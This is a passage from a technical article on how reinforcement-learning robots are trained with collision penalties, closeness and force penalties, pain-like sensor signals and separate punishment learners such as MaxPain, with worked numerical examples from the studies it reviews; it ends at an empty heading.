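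One group of agents received this signal as punishment, subtracted from the reward. A second group received it as an extra input, which Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues call nociceptive input, with no effect on the reward. A third group received both, and a fourth received neither. An automatic search set each group's learning settings, including the size of the punishment. It set the maximum punishment at 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for reaching the target.

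During training, the punished agents accumulated 44% more positioning error than agents with only the reward, and 50% more of the damage signal that the punishment was supposed to reduce. By the end of training, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The agents with nociceptive input learned about as fast as those with only the reward and finished with 31% less positioning error, but that difference was not statistically significant. They finished with significantly less damage signal than the punished agents. Nociceptive input was clearly better than punishment, but the evidence that it was better than reward alone is weak.

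Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that punishment slows learning because the agent receives only the sum of reward and punishment, so a reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 looks the same as a reward of 10. Their learning algorithm may also contribute. It is an actor-critic method that changes the actor only when the outcome is better than the critic predicted. A punished movement therefore lowers the prediction but does not directly teach the actor to avoid that movement. The arm's shape may be another reason. Its elbow bends only one way, so there is essentially one posture for each target, and for targets at the edge of its reach, that posture is punished.

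In their follow-up paper, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter compared four ways of increasing the punishment towards the joint limit. All four led to 16 to 71% more positioning error during training than reward alone. But the version that learned most slowly had the best final results. Its average error was 24 millimetres, against 39 for reward alone, and its damage signal was less than half as large, although neither difference was statistically significant. The paper describes this version as a smooth exponential curve, but the printed formula gives nearly the full punishment throughout the outer 10% of the range, so it is unclear which shape produced these results.

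In 2009, Tamosiunaite and two colleagues reported that punishment sped up learning for an arm that was punished at its joint limits. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that this result was lucky, because the earlier study did not search systematically for good learning settings and used only one target and one starting position at a time.

*Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) provides a clearer counterexample. Without a collision penalty, a robot hand learning in simulation spent a long time forcing its fingertips into the piano, which the simulator's soft materials allowed. With the penalty, it improved much faster at first, but both versions eventually played equally well. The penalty discouraged a useless habit, whereas the arm was also punished for postures its task required.

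### Raising the penalty as the agent improves

Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small collision penalty, so that a beginner can practise, and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In the driving example, the penalty could start at 50 and rise towards 950 once only one trip in ten ended in a crash. If it rose faster than the car's driving improved, the car would park. The small early penalty does not change which policy is best in the end, because the final stage of training uses the true penalty. They also mention starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, which would let training begin further down the table.

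Several recent robot designs use such a schedule. For the walking part of their program, Singh and Makhabel start the penalty on jerky movements at 0.1 and raise it to 0.4, so that it doesn't suppress early exploration. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) increases the penalties for collisions and leaving the road while reducing the reward for progress to zero. *SEA-Nav* also follows a schedule, but its increasingly frequent rewinds change the consequences of a collision rather than the size of the penalty.

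*CLOT* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots remotely, ties the increase in penalties to the robot's performance. After each training iteration in which the robot completes enough of its movements, the program multiplies the scale of the penalties by 1.000003. The scale starts at 0.05 and takes about a million such iterations to reach 1. It stays the same when the robot completes too few movements, which protects a slow learner better than a fixed timetable would.

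Engineers' use of schedules does not show that schedules work better than a fixed penalty. Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) came closer to testing this in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although they introduced the penalty all at once instead of increasing it gradually. They trained a simulated robot to find objects in furnished rooms using a camera. Collisions carried no penalty for the first million episodes, and each one carried a penalty of 0.5 for the next two million. In unfamiliar rooms, the robot then reached its target without a collision in 63.3% of attempts, compared with 60.0% when trained with no penalty and 61.2% when trained with a penalty of 0.1 from the start. The delayed penalty was five times as large as the early one, so the small improvement could come from its size rather than its timing. Training another robot with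 a penalty of 0.5 from the start would have separated these two explanations.

In tests on a real wheeled robot, with 15 attempts for each version, two-stage training succeeded four times and training with a penalty from the start succeeded once, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. A version that also received a warning of likely collisions succeeded 12 times. In these trials a laser scanner supplied the warning, which the other versions did not have, so much of the improvement probably came from better sensing.

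Starting with a low penalty also leads to more collisions during training, which matters little in a simulator but could destroy a real robot. If the agent learns from a replay buffer, the program has to recalculate the stored rewards each time the penalty rises, or the agent will keep learning the old penalty from earlier collisions. A schedule that ends at 10 million only postpones the numerical problems. By then the car should crash no more than once in 100,000 trips, so the network must learn from huge errors that it rarely encounters.

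## Penalising closeness and force as well as contact

A penalty for contact gives a robot no reason to keep any particular distance from an obstacle. The penalty is zero whether the robot is one millimetre from the surface or one metre from it, so if time or distance is also penalised, the best path around the obstacle almost touches it. Suppose a robot starts one metre from the centre of a round column 60 centimetres across and has to reach the point one metre from the centre on the opposite side. If the robot were a point, the shortest path would follow the surface and measure 2.09 metres. Staying 10 centimetres clear of the column adds about 7 centimetres to the path, and staying 20 centimetres clear adds about 16. If each centimetre travelled lowers the return by 0.01, these margins lower it by 0.07 and 0.16, and nothing in the reward makes up for the loss.

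Randomness can lead an agent to keep some distance from a hazard, as random moves did for SARSA at the cliff. Moving an obstacle slightly between runs has a similar effect, but only within the range of positions used in training. The four-legged robot in *GLST* had a collision penalty but still often hit things because it cut corners too aggressively.

### A robot arm and two hidden pillars

In November 2026 Ziyi Hao tested a remedy in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. A simulated robot arm had to bring its tip to a target behind two upright pillars, each with a radius of 30 millimetres. The learning program received the tip's position and velocity and the target's position, but no information about the pillars. The pillars stood in nearly the same places in every episode, drifting by up to 15 millimetres, so the program could learn the layout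 from its rewards. After training, Hao widened the pillars in stages to a radius of 55 millimetres, which the program could not detect.

The arm gained 5 for reaching the target and lost 0.05 for every step, plus 0.2 for every step its tip spent inside a pillar. (The simulated pillars had no substance, so the arm could pass through them and carry on.) Smaller terms rewarded progress and smooth movement. One version of the reward also had a penalty for closeness:

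penalty = 1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)²

Here d is the horizontal distance in millimetres from the tip to the pillar's surface, and it is set to 0 inside the pillar. The penalty at each step is 1.5 at the surface, 0.38 at 40 millimetres, 0.09 at 60 millimetres and 0 beyond 80 millimetres. The idea comes from path planning, where engineers have long steered robots with an imaginary force that pulls them towards the goal and pushes them away from obstacles.

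Hao trained each version 30 times from different random seeds and tested every trained program on 50 targets. With the closeness penalty, the tip came no nearer to a pillar than 47.9 millimetres on average. Without it, the figure was 9.6 millimetres. At the original width, the two versions reached the target without a collision about equally often, but the results diverged as the pillars grew:

| Pillar radius | Safe success with the closeness penalty | Safe success without it |
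|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% |
| 45 mm | 94.3% | 22.8% |
| 50 mm | 93.5% | 17.2% |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% |

The program could not sense the pillars, so the arm followed the same path whatever their width, and each millimetre added to the radius reduced the clearance by a millimetre. Without the closeness penalty, the average clearance had fallen to zero by a radius of 40 millimetres. With the penalty, the average clearance was still 22.9 millimetres at a radius of 55 millimetres, although some runs and targets had less, and 5.3% of attempts ended in a collision.

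The margin settled well short of 80 millimetres because the penalty flattens towards its outer edge. Moving out from 10 to 20 millimetres reduces the arm's penalty by 0.30 per step, while moving from 60 to 70 reduces it by only 0.07. The disadvantage of extra travel doesn't shrink in the same way, so at some point it outweighs the reduction in penalty from a wider path.

### Raising the contact penalty instead

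The closeness penalty also applies inside the pillars, where it raises the total penalty from 0.2 to 1.7 per step. This larger penalty for contact might explain the result by itself. To check, Hao removed the closeness penalty and trained the arm with contact penalties of 5 and 10 (25 and 50 times the original), using ten runs for each.

The clearance was 9.9 millimetres with a penalty of 5 and 17.3 millimetres with a penalty of 10. At the greatest pillar width, the safe success rates were 8.8% and 18.0% respectively. Only one of the ten runs with a penalty of 5, and two of the ten with a penalty of 10, reached the target safely at least half the time, compared with all 30 runs that had the closeness penalty. The penalty of 10 cut collisions at the original width from 6.5% to 1.0%, probably by making it worthwhile to allow for the pillars' drift. But no training episode contained a wider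 pillar, so the arm was never penalised for hitting one. Hao does not rule out that an even larger penalty would work, though it might also overwhelm the reward for reaching the target.

Adding the pillars' positions and distances to the program's inputs did not help either. Without a closeness penalty, the arm still collided in 83.1% of attempts at the greatest width. With the penalty, it collided in at most 1.2%. Hao suggests that a penalty of 0.2 was too small to make a detour worthwhile even with this information, but did not test this. Two other learning algorithms showed the same pattern. At the greatest width, their safe success rates were about 85% with the closeness penalty, and 3% and 5% without it.

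The closeness penalty also sped up learning, because it applied before the arm touched anything. Collisions stopped for good after a median of 15,000 training steps, compared with 127,500 without the penalty.

### What the margin costs

The arm's paths grew by about 19%, from 0.48 to 0.57 metres. The arm also failed to reach 5.7% of the targets at the original width, mostly ones at the far edge of the target area, and Hao did not establish why.

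A designer still has to choose the width of the penalty zone and the weight of the penalty. When Hao doubled the weight from 1.5 to 3, the clearance rose to 68 millimetres and collisions almost disappeared, but in three runs out of ten the arm never learned to reach the target. A beginner given too large a crash penalty stays parked in much the same way. Halving the original weight gave a clearance of 25 millimetres, and at the greatest width the arm collided in 43% of attempts.

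The learned margin is also fixed. The program had memorised where the pillars stood, so it would be useless if the workspace layout changed. For comparison, Hao ran a conventional planner that could see the pillars and steered with a repulsive force of the kind that inspired the penalty. It kept about 49 millimetres away at every width and never collided, but it reached only 90% of the targets and its paths were more than twice as long.

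The experiment covers one simulated task and tracks only the tip of the arm, so a collision at the elbow would not have counted. Hao also did not try the obvious alternative of training with pillars of varying width. With wide pillars in some episodes, the arm might have learned to keep a margin through a penalty for hitting them, without any closeness term.

### Shaping that cancels out

A closeness penalty deliberately changes which path is best, whereas much of the theory of reward shaping is about avoiding such changes. In a well-known failure, a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and described a form that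 avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the task.

Suppose the potential is 0 far from a pillar, −1 near it and −4 right beside it. A robot that passes right beside the pillar goes through states with potentials of 0, −1, −4, −1 and 0. With γ at 1, its four steps add −1, −3, +3 and +1 to the reward, which sum to 0 because the rewards for moving away cancel the penalties for approaching. With γ at 0.9, the discounted amounts are −0.9, −2.34, +2.51 and +0.73, which also sum to 0.

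Over a path of n steps, the total is always

γⁿ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential at the goal is 0, the length of the path drops out as well. A path that stays far from the pillar therefore gains no advantage over one that skims it, and the step cost again favours skimming.

A plain closeness penalty subtracts 1, 4 and 1 from the robot's reward in the three states near the pillar and never adds them back. Without discounting, skimming the pillar loses 6 in total, so the robot should take the wider path whenever the extra steps lose less than that. This is why Hao's penalty could create a margin and potential-based shaping could not, although both have "potential" in their names.

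*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose value estimates start out equal to the potentials. A low potential near obstacles therefore works like a low starting estimate, which the agent corrects once it finds that skimming past them does no harm. This suits a designer who is happy with the behaviour the reward leads to and only wants fewer crashes during learning.

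Anyone who adds a term of another form has to check for loops like the cyclist's. Hao's arm received 1 for every metre it moved towards the target, and that term did not penalise it for moving away. Moving five centimetres away and back earns 0.05, but the two steps bring penalties of 0.10, so the loop reduces the total reward. *GLST* avoids the problem by rewarding the robot only when it gets closer to its goal than it has been before.

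### Closing speed and impact speed

A collision penalty alone scores a near miss the same as careful driving. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for risky driving, based for example on the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Distance alone is a cruder measure of danger. A car ten metres behind another is fairly safe if both travel at the same speed, but if it is closing at five metres per second it will hit the other car in two seconds. The penalty starts when the time to collision falls below a threshold, and in some designs it doubles each time the remaining time halves.

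A penalty based only on time to collision would also miss a robot driving parallel to a wall one millimetre away, because the robot is not getting any closer to the wall. A machine that works in tight spaces therefore needs a penalty based on distance as well.

Neither measure reflects how bad the collision would be. One formula in the review makes the penalty depend on the speed at impact:

penalty = x × (v² + 0.5)

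When x is 1 and v is in metres per second, the penalty for a collision is 1.5 at a speed of 1 and 100.5 at a speed of 10. The 0.5 keeps the penalty above zero for very slow contact. Squaring the speed is a natural choice because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed.

The exponent on speed determines how many minor collisions the agent will accept to avoid a serious one. If the penalty is proportional to speed, ten bumps at one metre per second carry the same total penalty as one crash at ten metres per second. If it is proportional to the square of the speed, it takes 100 bumps to match the crash, and if it is proportional to the cube, it takes 1,000. A fixed penalty has an exponent of 0, so two bumps carry a larger total penalty than the crash.

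Grading the penalty also matters when a collision is unavoidable. If the penalty is fixed, a car that is too close and too fast to stop receives the same amount whether or not it brakes, so it has no incentive to brake. Under the squared formula, braking from 10 to 8 metres per second before the impact reduces the penalty by 36, while braking from 4 to 2 reduces it by 12. The penalty Sisask et al. gave their simulated cars rises more slowly, by only half when the speed doubles from 10 to 20 metres per second.

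A high exponent brings back the rare, very large errors that make value estimates unsteady. Some designers grade the penalty by what the car hit, and others by the damage a simulator calculates. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the damage figure is extremely hard to obtain on a real road.

### A force penalty that levels off

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PPL*, used a curve that bends the other way. They trained a four-legged robot to crawl through low tunnels without cameras or other sensors that look outwards. Contact with the head, trunk or hips carried a fixed penalty plus one that depended on the force:

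λ × (1 − e^(−μ × force))

where λ and μ are constants that set the penalty's maximum and how soon it gets there. It reaches 63% of its maximum when μ × force is 1, 86% at 2 and 98% at 4. The robot therefore pays noticeably more for a push than for a light brush, but hardly more for a violent blow than for a hard push.

Ma and colleagues chose the force term to make learning easier. To get free of a tunnel ceiling, the robot has to adjust all twelve joints together, and in their experience an on-off penalty gives too little guidance for that. With the force term, even a slight improvement in posture reduces the penalty. They counted only the horizontal part of the force, because that part stops the robot from moving forward. An on-off penalty was enough for the legs, which the robot can free one at a time.

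The real robot, which is 20 centimetres high when it crouches, got through a 22-centimetre tunnel in nine out of ten attempts forwards, nine backwards and seven sideways. The paper reports no test with only the force term removed, so the case for including that term is based mainly on the researchers' experience.

The best penalty curve depends on its purpose. If a designer wants to prevent the worst injuries, the penalty should keep rising steeply. A curve that levels off suits a beginner that is still learning to avoid frequent, mostly harmless contact, and it also limits the size of any single error.

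### Robot skin and pain reflexes

Penalising force requires a force sensor. The same sensor can trigger a reflex, which ends the present contact but doesn't change what the robot will do next time. Most hardware that engineers describe as giving robots a sense of pain is built for reflexes.

Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* describes an early example that sorted contact into three classes. Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin presented it in 2016 on an industrial arm with a touch-sensitive fingertip. In response to light pain, the arm draws back smoothly and returns when the contact ends. Moderate pain makes it draw back faster and further. In response to severe pain, its motors only support its own weight and damp its movements, because the arm may already be damaged and moving it could make the damage worse. This avoids a more violent withdrawal, which would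 have been a simpler rule but might have hurt both the robot and the person beside it.

*Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) replaces the classes with a continuous "pain gain" computed from the pressure on a skin-covered arm. If the pressure rises during the withdrawal, the arm adjusts its movement. After withdrawing, the arm returns to where it was and continues its task, even if the same obstacle is still there.

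Newer electronic skins do more of this work themselves. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a skin that triggers protective movements without a central processor and can locate damage to itself. TechSpot explains that each sensor sends regular pulses to confirm that it works, so missing pulses from one patch indicate damage. In tests, an arm covered with the skin pulled away from excessive pressure. Łysoń's *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (November 2026) describes a robot hand from China whose skin makes it pull back from a needle but also lets it grip a pencil lead half a millimetre thick.

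Some of these reflexes change with experience. *Self‐Powered Neuromorphic Touch Sensors Based on Triboelectric Devices*, a review, lists four properties that an artificial nociceptor should copy from a living one. It should respond only above a threshold, keep responding while the harmful stimulus lasts, return to normal afterwards, and become more sensitive after an injury.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli*, demonstrated the last of these with a robot hand. The hand stayed in place when pressed at 10 kilopascals for 0.21 seconds but withdrew when the same pressure lasted 0.49 seconds. The system then lowered its threshold, and the hand withdrew after 0.06 seconds the next time. This protects the hand sooner, but it would also make the hand withdraw from the earlier 0.21-second touch. In separate tests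 of the sensor, the extra sensitivity was present 1.4 seconds after a strong press and gone after 4 seconds.

The opposite adjustment is also useful. *Experimental demonstration of third-order memristor-based artificial sensory nervous system for neuro-inspired robotics* (2025) describes a robot arm that learned to ignore about 71% of safe, familiar stimuli while still reacting to threatening ones. The arm stored what it learned in memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the signals that have passed through them. In both machines, experience changes when the reflex fires but does not teach the robot to take another route.

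### From skin to learning signal

The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* calls "pain" a shorthand for learning from an external stimulus. An agent can learn avoidance, in the sense used so far, only if the skin's signal is part of its reward.

*DexSkin* (2025) describes a robot that learned in this way to pick up blueberries. Its first policy, copied from human demonstrations without a sense of touch, tended to crush the berries. A second policy then learned on the real robot to make small corrections to the first. It lost reward whenever the skin on the gripper measured a force above a set threshold, and also when it made large corrections. The robot's grip became gentler and it damaged significantly fewer berries. Unlike most pain reflexes, which protect the robot, this penalty protected the object in the gripper.

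A force threshold works for blueberries because force bruises them. Force is a poorer guide to damage in general, because a firm handshake can press harder than a blade that cuts the skin. Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, trained a neural network on 300 recordings of ordinary touches to an undamaged skin. They classify a sudden departure from the learned patterns as pain, and a lasting departure as damage only if pain came first.

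Strong but harmless contact set off no false damage alarms. However, the system scored only 0.653 at telling damaged from intact skin, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. It did better than a simple threshold, but a penalty based on it would often be wrong, so an agent would go unpenalised for some damage and learn to avoid some harmless contact.

A robot can use the same skin for a reflex and a penalty, as Porr's robot used its bumpers both to turn away and to learn. If the penalty grows with the force and duration of contact, a fast reflex keeps it small by limiting both, so the agent has little reason to stop touching the needle. Adding a fixed penalty to the graded one each time the reflex fires would restore that reason.

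## Learning punishment separately from reward

Most of the designs so far add the pain signal to the same total as every other reward, so later gains can cancel the penalties for earlier injuries. A delivery robot that earns 10 points for each parcel and loses 50 for falling down a staircase is ahead after six parcels. That may be a fair way to count if the fall only scratched its casing, but if the fall wrecked its motors, the robot can't deliver any more parcels.

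In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Pranav Mahajan, Ben Seymour and colleagues point out that the usual methods for deciding how much to explore accept early losses in exchange for later gains. This fails when damage builds up beyond repair, or when the agent dies before it can use what it has learned. A robot's fatal fall does lower a single total of reward and punishment, because the robot misses all later rewards, but it can only learn this by falling.

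Animal brains seem to handle punishment and reward in separate systems. This may simply be because a nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so the brain has to represent losses some other way. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, argued that the separation also has a computational advantage, and proposed an algorithm called MaxPain to support the claim.

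### MaxPain and the worst case

MaxPain gives positive rewards to one learner and negative rewards to another. The reward learner uses ordinary Q-learning, which values an action by the best that can follow it. The punishment learner replaces the maximum in the update with a minimum:

Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α × [r⁻ + γ × min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a)]

Here r⁻ is the reward if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The result predicts what would happen if the agent did the most harmful thing at every later step.

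In the five-cell corridor, Q-learning confined the collision penalty to cell 1, because a perfect agent can always turn there. In the worst case, the robot never turns, so driving ahead from cell n is worth −0.9ⁿ⁻¹, the same as when the robot could only drive ahead. The penalty therefore still affects cell 5, where driving ahead is worth −0.656. Turning is worth 0 in every cell.

A weight then combines the two predictions. Suppose turning in cell 1 leads to a short route worth 1, and turning in cell 3 leads to a longer one worth 0.6. In cell 3, the reward learner's value for driving ahead is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, which is more than 0.6, so an ordinary Q-learner drives up to the wall. If the reward learner has weight w and the punishment learner has weight 1 − w, driving ahead scores 0.81w − 0.81(1 − w) and turning scores 0.6w. The robot turns in cell 3 unless w is above 0.79.

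Elfwing and Seymour tested the algorithm in a grid world and on a delayed version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The main improvement came early in training, when the agents explored much more safely.

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, compared best-case and worst-case predictions in a small maze whose only signal was −0.1 for hitting a wall. The best-case predictions gave every cell a value of 0, while the worst-case predictions gave cells beside a wall a value of −1, the discounted sum of endless collisions (−0.1 / (1 − 0.9)). Cells one step further away had a value of −0.9, and the safest cells had a value of −0.81.

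They also let agents learn in this maze by trial and error, running each method once. The best-case agent wandered at random throughout. The worst-case agent soon moved towards the goal, but then found two safe cells and stayed in them for long periods. The goal carried no reward in this test, so the agent had no reason to leave.

The punishment learner's worst-case predictions also fail to distinguish dangers that the robot can easily avoid from those it cannot. Moving next to a wall at walking pace gets the same low value as moving there too fast to stop, because in the worst case both end in a collision.

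### Which learner steers the robot

Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe later replaced the tables with neural networks and called the result Deep MaxPain. *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* (2019) describes a related actor-critic method meant to control robots more directly. Tests of Deep MaxPain and its successors used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision.

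In these tests, whichever learner predicted the larger amount at each moment steered the robot, with no fixed weight between them. The reward learner had a discount factor of 0.99 and the punishment learner 0.9, so the goal influenced steering from farther away than collisions did. If collisions do not end the run, the worst predicted punishment beside a wall is −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5, as large as the reward for the goal. One step farther from the wall, it is −4.5, and the reward learner steers only if the goal is within 11 steps. With one more step, the limit rises to 21 steps.

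These figures hold once both learners have finished learning. Before the robot first reaches the goal, the reward learner predicts 0 everywhere, and after a few collisions the punishment learner takes control near the walls. That would explain why such robots stop colliding early in training. As the value of the goal spreads through the maze, the reward learner controls more of the robot's movement.

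The punishment learner also needs examples of harm, and a robot that avoids pain stops producing them. Lipton and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary replay buffers. To address it, Wang and Uchibe kept two buffers and sorted each step by how likely a pain-seeking policy would have been to take it. They also replaced the strict maximum and minimum with weighted averages. With this change alone, their method produced shorter routes and fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain. Adding the second buffer improved the results further in two mazes, but in the third, which had three rooms, it shortened the routes and increased the collisions.

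The most awkward result for the two-learner argument came from a method with one learner and one reward. It valued each state by the average over the possible next actions instead of the best one, and it avoided collisions impressively in two of the three mazes. In the corridor, this averaging would make driving ahead worth −0.45 in cell 2, −0.20 in cell 3 and −0.04 in cell 5. Fear can therefore spread backwards without a separate learner, as long as the single learner is less optimistic about what the robot will do next. (The averages come from five runs per method, and the ranking was sensitive to the settings.)

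### Linking the two learners

In Deep MaxPain, the reward learner's estimates take no account of danger, and the punishment learner has a say only when the robot picks an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, linked them earlier. The probability that the reward side chooses an action is now proportional to

p(a) × e^(η × Q⁺(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the pain-avoiding policy would choose it, and a smaller η gives that policy more influence. Suppose the reward learner alone would drive ahead 88% of the time, but the pain-avoiding policy would do so only 10% of the time. The combined probability is 45%. The same weighting enters the value update, so a reward that lies beyond a dangerous move counts for less in the reward learner's own estimates.

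The link can do harm early on, when a policy based on few experiences may give almost no probability to actions the robot has hardly tried. Wang and Uchibe therefore mixed each policy with random choice before passing it to the other learner. In the robot tests, random choice made up 60% of the mixture.

In the same three mazes, the linked version learned slightly more slowly at first but ended with steadier collision rates than the 2024 method and routes of competitive length. The comparison may favor the linked version because it used an η of 10,000 for the 2024 method, taken as the best setting from the earlier study. That study had found 100 or 1,000 to be best for the two-buffer version, depending on the maze.

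### Fear that fades with experience

Mahajan and colleagues left the ordinary Q-learner intact, with rewards and punishments in one sum, and added a fear system that learns only how much pain to expect in each state. Fear raises the score of withdrawing and of nothing else:

score of withdrawing = (1 − ω) × Q + ω × expected pain

score of any other action = (1 − ω) × Q

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the fear. Suppose going forward has a Q-value of 0.5, withdrawing has a Q-value of 0.3, and the expected pain is 0.4. With ω at 0.1, going forward scores higher, at 0.45 to 0.31 for withdrawing. With ω at 0.5, withdrawing scores higher, at 0.35 to 0.25 for going forward. Psychologists call this influence a Pavlovian bias because the urge to withdraw does not depend on whether withdrawing leads to a better outcome.

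In the flexible version, ω follows the agent's uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, and ω is this average multiplied by a constant, up to a maximum of 1. With a constant of 6.5, an average error of 0.1 gives an ω of 0.65, and an average error of 0.02 gives 0.13. As the agent learns its surroundings, its errors shrink, and so does the fear. But the average starts at 0 in the simulations, so the agent has no fear until something surprises it. A pleasant surprise also raises the fear as much as an equally large painful one, because the average uses only the size of the errors.

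The main simulation was a grid with a goal worth 1, painful cells worth −0.1 and a one-in-ten chance that a move would slip sideways. Each agent made 1,000 trips to the goal. Agents with a constant ω of 0.1 or 0.5 accumulated less pain than an ordinary Q-learner, and the more fearful agent, at 0.5, was safer but slower. At 0.9 the agent pursued the goal poorly, and because a trip ended only at the goal, it did badly on both speed and pain. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with ω at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 rather than 0 because the slips never became predictable.

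This comparison favours the flexible agent in two ways. Mahajan and colleagues searched for the flexible agent's best constants in each environment, while the fixed agents used only three values of ω. They claim only that some settings ease the trade-off between safety and speed. The fear system also learned beforehand which way to withdraw from each cell, by training in the same grid on punishments alone. They treat this training as a stand-in for evolution, but the ordinary Q-learner had none.

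#### A larger reward behind a painful patch

Constant fear can also keep an agent from learning the value of a reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, behind a patch of painful cells that carried a penalty of at least 0.5 to cross. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and an ordinary Q-learner ended up in each arm about equally often. As the constant ω rose, the value of the larger reward spread less far back from the right arm, because the agent seldom went there.

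Mahajan and colleagues regard this as a soft upper limit on losses, which the agent respects even when a much larger reward would follow. If a painful cell really does only 0.1 worth of damage, the fearful agent is making a mistake, because it gives up a large reward to avoid a small harm. But if the cell does permanent damage, the designer set the penalty too low, and the agent's fear partly corrects the error.

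In another maze, whose three routes differed in painfulness, more fear made the agent safer only until ω reached about 0.7. Beyond that, the agent spent so long looking for a reward among the pain-free cells that its slips could cause more total pain than a quick crossing.

### Twenty-eight people and a jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people adjust their fear in this way by putting 28 volunteers in virtual reality with a series of jellyfish. Each jellyfish turned one of four colours, and the volunteer had to touch it or pull back. A wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock. For two of the colours, the right response prevented the shock four times out of five throughout the experiment. For the other two, the response made no difference in the first half of the experiment, when 50% of trials brought a shock, and affected the outcome only in the second half.

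Over 240 trials, the volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Guessing would have led to about 120, and someone who knew the rules from the start would have received about 66. The researchers expected fear to cause needless withdrawals, slow touching and speed up withdrawal, especially while the outcomes were uncontrollable. Direct measures of choices and reaction times gave no statistically significant support for this.

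In support of this, a model with a flexible ω predicted the choices better than one with a constant ω, and it also did better when the models had to predict reaction times. In the fitted model, ω fell over the course of the experiment. But the largest improvement came from a simpler addition, a fixed preference for one response, which for most volunteers was touching.

Uncertainty only ever fell in this experiment, so anything else that made people bolder over time, such as getting used to the shocks, could produce a similar pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stringent test would also include colours whose outcomes become less certain halfway through. The experiment is, as they present it, only basic evidence that a flexible bias can describe human behaviour.

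If this is right, anxiety and chronic pain may involve a fear that persists after the surroundings become predictable. Treatment would then aim to help patients see what they can control, instead of just weakening their fear. The patient who stood outside a coffee shop and looked at people's clothes was reducing her uncertainty in a similar way.

### Agents that infer their own pain

After an injury, an animal is also uncertain about its own body, because it cannot directly observe whether a hurt leg has healed. Putting weight on the leg could show whether it has healed but might injure it again, while resting the leg protects it but reveals little. Mahajan, Seymour and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan model pain and injury as a decision problem of this kind, in which the agent has to estimate a hidden state and act on the estimate.

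Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built a much simpler agent that estimates whether it is in pain. The agent moves around a grid of 49 cells and earns a reward for every step it spends on a cell with food. The program calculates a "happiness" score from the food and, in some versions, also from the agent's expectations. A negative score counts as a harmful observation, and any other score counts as a harmless one. The agent uses these observations to update its probability of being in pain, and the program subtracts a multiple of this "pain-belief" from the reward.

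In the normal version, one harmful observation raises the belief from about 0.05 to 0.67, and one harmless observation brings it back below 0.1. In the "chronic pain" version, harmful observations are as likely without pain as with it, so no observation changes the belief, which stays at about 0.78.

| Food collected, simplest happiness score | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
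| Food in one place, 2,500 steps | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps, 5,000 steps | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |

The gains are large, but the pain in these agents was in effect a fixed penalty at each step. In the simplest version, happiness depended on food alone and could never be negative, so even the normal agent never made a harmful observation. With moving food, the best normal agent lost about 0.05 at every step and the best chronic agent about 0.70. Every run had a fixed length, so this constant penalty did not change the best policy, but it could still speed up the search for food. If value estimates start at 0, as they commonly do, the penalty makes every cell the agent has tried look worse than the ones it has not.

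The settings that worked best fit this explanation. The best agents without pain moved randomly 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the best agents with pain. When the happiness score already compared food with a fixed aspiration level, pain made almost no difference in the stationary task. Agents got 2,272 units of food without pain, 2,269 with normal pain and 2,270 with chronic pain.

The best chronic agent's well-being was about 0 on the food and negative everywhere else, which Petrowski and Gašić liken to the search for relief in addiction. Subtracting 0.70 from a food reward of 0.7 gives the same pattern. The experiment is evidence that a constant penalty can encourage exploration, but the grid contained nothing harmful, so it has little bearing on how agents learn to avoid injury.

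### One signal or two

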